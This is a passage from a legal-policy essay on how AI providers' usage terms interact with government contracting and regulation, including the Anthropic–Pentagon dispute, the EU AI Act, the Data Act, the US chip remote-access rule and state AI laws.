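However, a use can be lawful even if elected representatives have never considered and approved it. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use a language model to assemble files on millions of Americans from commercial data. If existing law allows this, it does so largely because nobody foresaw it. A supplier's refusal can draw attention to such a gap, as Anthropic's did. The supplier may also know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude can't reliably distinguish a soldier from a farmer, that weakness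 remains even though the Pentagon has the authority to decide how to fight a war.

A seller can normally refuse to supply a product for a particular use. The recruiting firm may decline to sell its tool to an employer that plans to reject everyone automatically, and Anthropic has a similar freedom. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) suggests that the First Amendment may also protect this freedom. The argument is based on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. It would be stronger against an order to retrain Claude than against an order to delete a contract restriction, because training might count as expression.

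The two principles are usually compatible. Democratic control gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject a contract with conditions it dislikes, and the seller's freedom gives Anthropic a good reason to walk away. Neither justifies punishing the company elsewhere for saying no. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth told Anthropic, and the company had offered to help with the transition. In the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), technology industry groups argue that using national security findings to settle commercial disputes is unlawful and threatens companies' ability to serve the government.

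The case would be harder if only one company had a capability that the country urgently needed. Its refusal could then prevent the military from carrying out a lawful operation, and a government might reasonably try to compel the company. The Defense Production Act might allow this, although its use to remove a developer's restrictions is untested. The Pentagon did not make that argument against Anthropic, because it already had replacements.

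Anthropic's two bans no longer restrain the Pentagon, which can now use rivals' models for the work the bans keep Claude out of. But the dispute probably helped lead OpenAI to add a limit on surveillance, which it did after critics compared the two companies' positions. A term can therefore influence a government through publicity even when the provider can't enforce it. That requires companies to be willing to state their limits openly, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes doing so riskier. The government could reduce the risk by reserving the supply chain label for suppliers that conceal what their products do, and simply not buying from those that disclose a limit it can't accept.

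## How regulation uses, requires and overrides the terms

A government can only bargain over a provider's terms as a customer, or punish the provider for refusing the government's terms, but its laws can affect every contract at once, including contracts between private companies. Some laws only require providers to disclose their terms. Others base legal duties on what the terms permit, require providers to include or enforce certain terms, or override terms the parties agreed to.

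| Law | Effect on the contracts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must document their use policies | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A stated purpose can decide who has which duties, and suppliers must sign agreements | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services must act against users' illegal activity | In force since August 2023 |
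| US remote-access rule | Cloud hosts need to know who owns their customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU Data Act | Customers may switch, and some data terms are void | In force since September 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Contracts can't remove an injured person's claim | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| US AI LEAD Act | Would void some liability waivers | Apparently still a bill |
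| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish restrictions on use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties for large developers, none for customers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Disclosing the use policy

The EU's AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to CMS (2026). Their developers must include their acceptable use policy in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and in the information they give to companies that build on the model. Open-weight models under free licences are exempt unless they are powerful enough to be classed as a systemic risk.

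Klyman points out that the Act doesn't require developers to enforce these policies or restrict any particular use. The duty therefore changes little for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already publish their policies.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories fill out a standard form with their use policy, or a statement that none exists, and the uses they intend or restrict. They keep old versions of this documentation for ten years after releasing the model. These records could help a rejected applicant's lawyer who needs to know in 2030 what Anthropic's rules were in November 2026.

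The code's copyright chapter also requires one specific term, a ban on infringing uses, which signatories must include in their policies or contracts. The safety chapter bars signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators it covers, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This protection resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it concerns large-scale systemic risks, so it wouldn't clearly cover a sociologist testing for bias in hiring.

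### A customer that becomes an AI Act provider

The EU AI Act lists tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. It places most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. A recruiting firm that uses Anthropic's services to build such a tool and sells it under its own name is therefore a customer under its contract with Anthropic but a provider under the Act.

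If the firm sells its tool in the EU, it will have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works, keep logs, design it for human oversight, and assess its compliance before selling it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. A small company that breaches these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, so the maximum for a firm with a turnover of €5 million would be €150,000.

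None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for hiring tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending law that postponed them, the AI Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Moving to a new model might count as such a change, so the firm could lose its exemption if Anthropic retires the old one.

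Companies can also take on these duties by repurposing someone else's system. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer becomes an AI Act provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This matters less to the firm if it builds its own system on a model, since it is then an AI Act provider anyway. But if it bought a finished office assistant and adapted it to rank applicants, it would replace the developer as the AI Act provider of that system.

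The developer would still have to cooperate, including by supplying technical documentation, giving access for testing, and informing the firm of "known limitations and failure modes". For example, if the developer's own tests had shown that the assistant marked down people with career gaps, it would have to tell the firm. Neither Anthropic's usage policy nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement includes a commitment this specific.

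However, Article 25 exempts the developer from this duty if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore free the developer from having to hand over any documentation.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to qualify for this exception on hiring. Anthropic sets conditions for ranking candidates, which implies that customers may do it. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes employment actions only "without human review". Either company could qualify by prohibiting the use outright. If the firm then continued, it would be in breach of contract and would lack the information it needed to make its tool safe.

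### Whether a ban is credible

A developer could be tempted to write such a ban and ignore it, because the developer would keep the firm's $60,000 a year and avoid the cost of helping.

Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that a ban in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's overall presentation or examples promote the forbidden use. The system would then be high-risk from the start, and the provider would have the full set of duties. The exception for non-cooperation wouldn't help, because it covers only systems that someone else made high-risk.

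If a developer presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use, and so may take on the duties of an AI Act provider. That seems right for a specialised tool like the recruiting firm's, but it is harder to reconcile with the draft when the developer left the use open, because Article 25 shifts duties for a changed purpose only if the system wasn't already high-risk.

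This could make the contracts less useful. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies to draft their terms and marketing carefully and avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. A cautious lawyer might tell Anthropic to replace its detailed rules on reviewing rankings with a flat ban, at least for finished assistants. Honest customers would lose useful guidance, and the ban wouldn't change what other customers do.

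The draft looks mainly at how a company presents its system and doesn't directly address what the company knows about its customers. If a developer bans hiring uses, but its sales team watches a demonstration of the ranking tool and offers the firm a discount, the ban is plainly not credible. The harder case is a developer that never promotes hiring uses but notices 3,000 accounts ranking résumés and does nothing for a year. It could reply that these customers are misusing the product, since the Act treats a use outside the intended purpose as misuse, but it has in practice accepted the use by continuing to take payment for it knowingly.

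However, if a ban stopped counting only when the developer knew that customers were breaking it, developers would have a reason not to look, and some already sell access without keeping any record of customers' traffic. A better test would be whether the developer took reasonable steps to enforce the ban. A regulator could ask how many accounts the developer had warned or suspended for hiring uses. A developer that claimed the exception but had never acted against anyone would have to cooperate.

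The guidelines won't settle the matter, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Agreements that suppliers must sign

A firm that builds on a model through an API has a different route to the information it needs, under Article 25. The article requires the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the AI Act provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of what a supplier might provide, which makes clear that the duty covers a developer like Anthropic.

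For the recruiting firm, such an agreement could cover test results by type of use, advance notice of changes that affect rankings, and a contact who answers questions about faults. The firm could hardly have negotiated these terms with a $60,000 contract, but from December 2027 it can point out that the developer has a legal duty too. That duty may be hard to enforce, because the Act's list of EU-wide fines, as passed in 2024, covered AI Act providers, importers, distributors and users of high-risk systems, but not suppliers that fail to reach an agreement.

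The European Commission's AI Office may publish model terms for some of these contracts. They would be voluntary, but a small customer could use them to show a supplier what a reasonable agreement looks like.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. On Bedrock, Anthropic supplies the model and AWS runs it, so the firm presumably needs a written agreement with each. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this requirement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. If the firm downloads an open-weight model such as Qwen, Alibaba therefore appears to owe the firm a written agreement, even though it doesn't know the firm is using the model.

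### China's duty to act against users

Western providers mostly reserve a right to punish customers, but China requires providers to act against illegal use. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. As Klyman describes them, the measures require a provider to respond to illegal use by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. The provider must also keep records, report to the authorities, and have a service agreement with registered users.

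If Anthropic discovers that a customer is using its model to write fraudulent investment offers, it "may" suspend the customer under its terms. A Chinese company that made the same discovery and did nothing would break the law. That legal duty addresses one of the main weaknesses of private terms, that a provider can decide enforcing them isn't worth losing a customer.

How harmful mandatory enforcement is depends on what counts as illegal. China's February 2024 guidance lists 31 risks, including subverting state power and spreading false information. A company that must act and report will probably cut off people in doubtful cases, because the state may punish it for being too lenient but seldom for being too strict. A democracy could impose the same duty for fraud or child abuse material without applying it to speech.

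### What the US chip rule makes cloud hosts learn

The United States has long restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls. The opinion concluded that selling computing capacity through the cloud wasn't an export, so only the host's own terms could restrict these rentals.

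BIS narrowed the loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign-controlled or foreign-based companies. The rule covers customers with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

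Data centres that share work over a network are counted together towards the threshold. Suppose a host in Singapore rents 500 H100s to Chinese-owned companies at each of two sites. Each site provides about 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million, which is above it. Hosts already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

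A host therefore needs to know more than a customer's billing address in Dubai. It has to find out who ultimately owns the customer and how much capacity all such customers use together. It also has to watch for changes, because the rule covers chips that a host bought for a permitted use and later turned to a restricted one. A host can't easily plead ignorance, because US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and officials can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. The EU draft has no such standard for bans in the terms of service.

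Hosts will probably pass much of this on by contract, for instance by making customers declare their parent company and report any takeover. Similarly, one step up the supply chain, Nvidia now wants to see cloud firms' customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment.

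A rule proposed in 2024 would have required cloud hosts to verify foreign customers' identities using data on owners, payment and internet addresses, according to National Law Review. It doesn't appear to have become final. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Applicants for a licence must describe the buyer's checks on its own customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The House of Representatives passed a broader bill that month, the Remote Access Security Act. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected more customer verification to follow, but the bill doesn't appear to have become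 law.

The November rule concerns computing power, and its effect on companies that sell only a model's answers is less clear. Anthropic already bars companies if owners in unsupported regions hold more than 50% of them. A private contract therefore restricted customers by ownership, not only by address, before US law required cloud hosts to do so. However, only the state can back such a rule with criminal penalties.

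### Switching and unfair data terms

The EU Data Act overrides contracts more directly. Since 12 September 2025, a business that uses a cloud service in the EU has been able to start switching to another at any time with at most two months' notice. The switch should normally take no more than 30 days, and the old provider must help and hand over the customer's data. From 12 January 2027, the old provider may not charge for the switch.

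Bedrock almost certainly counts as a cloud service under the Act. A developer's own API probably does too, since it gives customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, but no court appears to have decided this. If such an API does count, a European recruiting firm that missed OpenAI's five-day window for leaving after an update could still leave under the Act. It could still owe a penalty for ending the contract early, because the Act doesn't treat such penalties as switching charges. The firm could take its prompts and past rankings, but not the model that produced the rankings.

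The Data Act also makes some unfair terms void when one business imposes them on another. This rule covers only terms about data, including liability for breaking data obligations. A clause can't exclude liability for gross negligence, and it is presumed unfair if it inappropriately limits what the other side can claim. If OpenAI leaked the firm's applicant records and the leak cost $500,000, the firm might argue that a $60,000 liability cap was inappropriate. It might also challenge a clause that lets a developer read confidential traffic in a way that seriously harms the firm's interests. Anthropic could reasonably defend its 30-day retention rule, since the rule helps it detect attacks.

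OpenAI can't avoid these provisions by choosing Irish law, because they apply in every EU country. But they don't protect the firm against a new acceptable use policy or a suspension for misuse, which aren't mainly about data. They also don't help an applicant, who isn't a party to the contract. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some of the switching rules for custom-made services and smaller providers, and the proposal appears to still be in the legislative process.

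### Liability that a contract can't remove

Liability caps and waivers bind only the parties, but some legislators want to limit them. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by an AI product sue its developer under federal law, for example over a defective design. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights under the law or unreasonably limited liability. The bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both pass it first.

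It is unclear how much such a law would help the recruiting firm. The firm's promise to reimburse OpenAI for applicants' claims doesn't waive the applicants' rights, because they still get their money. It only shifts the cost from OpenAI to the firm. A court might consider the promise an unreasonable limit on the developer's liability, but a legislature that wants developers to bear these losses should expressly address indemnities like this one.

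California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have voided any contract clause in which a developer shifted its liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to its products. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who wanted enough capacity to train such a model.

Another US bill, the RISE Act, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when licensed professionals use their products, if the developers disclose how the products work and where they fail. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and it doesn't appear to have passed either. Many contracts already require the professional to review the output and take responsibility for it, and the bill would write that division into law. The disclosure requirement has some merit, since a doctor can't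 check a diagnosis properly without knowing where the model tends to be wrong.

The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. If a robot arm run by a model breaks a warehouse worker's leg, the worker can claim from the arm's manufacturer and possibly from the model's developer, as the maker of a defective component. No contract can exclude that claim, but the companies may still agree among themselves who finally pays, so a customer's indemnity could keep its value. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. A separate EU proposal on AI liability might have helped rejected job applicants prove their claims, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

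### Frontier-safety laws and their neglect of customers

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours.

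Neither law imposes duties on a customer merely for using a model. The only SB 53 requirement that affects the contracts is that a developer must publish each new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Like any member of the public, the recruiting firm may report a serious incident but doesn't have to. Six months of unfair rankings wouldn't qualify, because California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

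This division makes sense, because the laws put duties on training and testing, which customer contracts barely mention. But the laws let each developer decide how to control its customers, even when a customer's misuse could cause a catastrophe. A state could ask developers to explain in their frameworks how they detect and stop dangerous customers, and then check whether they do.

Hiring laws mainly regulate employers that use AI and place few duties on developers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias each year, and to notify candidates at least ten business days before using them. Illinois has required employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring since January 2026. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will require larger businesses to notify applicants before using technology to replace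 human judgement in a hiring decision. The California rules will not apply if a person who understands the output analyses it and has the authority to change the decision.

California's test is close to Anthropic's review duty. An employer that skips the review in California must give applicants notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out, whereas under Anthropic's policy skipping it only puts the recruiting firm in breach of a contract that applicants can't enforce.

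### Filling gaps or shaping the law

Defenders of the terms see them as an effective stopgap until legislators catch up. The recruiting firm's case partly supports this view. Anthropic listed résumé screening as a high-risk use in June 2024, more than three years before the EU's duties for hiring tools will apply. Anthropic's current rule also covers customers in places with no law on AI in hiring.

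Existing law already covered part of this gap. EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 2018. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A recruiter who rejects everyone ranked below twentieth is in much the same position as that lender. Discrimination law applied to hiring long before anyone used a language model for it.

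A stopgap is also of little use if the company can remove it. Anthropic apparently removed its review duty for tools like the firm's for about 14 months. The EU delayed its own rules by 16 months, leaving applicants without them for even longer, but it did so by public vote and set a new date the firm can plan around.

Critics argue that terms let providers shape the law or escape it. Klyman describes use policies as a prominent form of self-regulation, and companies can cite them to argue that legislation is unnecessary. In 2023, for example, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House to report appropriate and inappropriate uses, but they did not commit to enforcing the limits. Article 25 strengthens this criticism because it lets a developer end a legal duty to cooperate by adding a sentence to its own terms.

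Laws can also shape the terms. Microsoft said it had merged its codes partly to align with the EU's AI Act, and the chip rule will give cloud hosts a reason to add questions about ownership. A provider with customers in many countries may find it cheaper to apply one strict rule everywhere. Applicants in a country without such a law would then benefit from a foreign one for as long as the provider kept the rule.

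Laws can also go unenforced. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that New York City had reviewed 32 companies under its hiring law and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential violations. A provider with access to the traffic could sometimes do better than an understaffed agency, at least for breaches that appear there.

On balance, the criticism is strongest where a law gives effect to a provider's terms without checking whether the provider enforces them. A developer that bans hiring uses and closes the accounts of firms that ignore the ban deserves some relief from the duty to help those firms. Without such a check, a developer that keeps collecting their fees would get the same relief just for writing the ban. The final EU guidelines could prevent this by requiring developers that rely on a ban to provide evidence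 that they enforce it, much as Microsoft requires its customers to prove that they kept their copyright filters on.
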